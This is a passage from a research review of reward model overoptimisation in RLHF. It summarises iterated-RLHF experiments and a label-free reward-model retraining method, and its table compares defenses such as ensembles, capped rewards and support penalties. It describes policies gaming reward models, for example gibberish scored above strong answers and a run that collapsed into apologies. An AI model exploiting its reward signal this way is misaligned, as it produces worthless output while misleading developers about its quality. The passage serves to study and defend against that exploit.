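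In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Each round used new comparisons on 1,000 prompts, then 6,000 steps of PPO with β at only 0.0001. The reward models became more robust from round to round, and the policies' gold scores rose. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth in every training setup they tested.

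Keeping the old comparisons worked much better than training on the latest ones alone. With people as raters, the four rounds would need 4,000 comparisons either way, but keeping the old ones means the reward models would process 10,000 pairs in total (1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 in turn) instead of 4,000. Restarting each round from the original policy was also safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. However, restarting means repeating all of the policy training each round.

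### Refreshing without new labels

In January 2026, Huang and colleagues, who also described the run that collapsed into apologies, presented a method that avoids the cost of labels. They feed the policy's hidden states (its internal numerical representation of a text) into the reward model. An added attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation of the response, and the combined version counts for more as training goes on. After each policy update, they retrain only this layer and the final scoring layer, which takes little extra time or memory.

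On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy from 28.4% to 34.5%. Retraining the scoring layer without the hidden states gave 31.0%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

The training pairs, however, come from the reward model's own scores. In each group of responses to a prompt, the highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. If an exploit scores highest, the update teaches the reward model to prefer it more. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores within a group, which would increase the exploit's lead.

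This is a concern for the reward model in the experiment, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, because the same model scored optimized gibberish above GPT-5's answers. The higher win rates show that the method improves ordinary answers, but not that it can correct an exploit. Without outside labels, the method can't serve as a moving audit.

### Correct the score, limit it or stay away from it

The table compares what each defense does when the reward model gives a worthless response a high score.

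| Defense | Effect on the wrong score | Main extra cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic ensemble | Lowers it if the members disagree | Several reward models | Errors that all members share |
| Dropping disagreements | Ignores it if the judges disagree | A second judge | Errors that both judges share |
| Capped reward | Limits its size | At least one reference response per prompt | Exploits that still rank first, especially under GRPO |
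| Support penalty | Leaves it wrong but keeps the policy away | Very little | Strange responses made of probable tokens |
| Retraining with new labels | Corrects it | New comparisons and more training each round | Exploits that arise between rounds or that raters also like |
| Retraining on the model's own scores | May correct it or make it worse | Very little | Exploits that already score highest |

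Adversarial retraining and training a judge on near-empty answers also correct wrong scores, while a plain KL penalty is meant to keep the policy away from outputs that are scored wrongly.

We can't rank these defenses by their published win rates, because the experiments used different policies, reward models and judges. Some papers do compare defenses directly. The support penalty beat a worst-case ensemble, and the capped reward beat a reward model made by averaging the weights of five others (70.8% against 60.7%). In both cases, though, the researchers had designed the winning method and had to choose the settings for its rivals.

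The defenses act at different points in training, so developers can combine them. Coste and colleagues needed both an ensemble and a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization under PPO. A cap could also make retraining more effective. If it slows the spread of an exploit, the policy is more likely to still be writing some ordinary answers when developers collect the next round of comparisons. Many of the pairs would then contain one answer that uses the exploit and one that doesn't.
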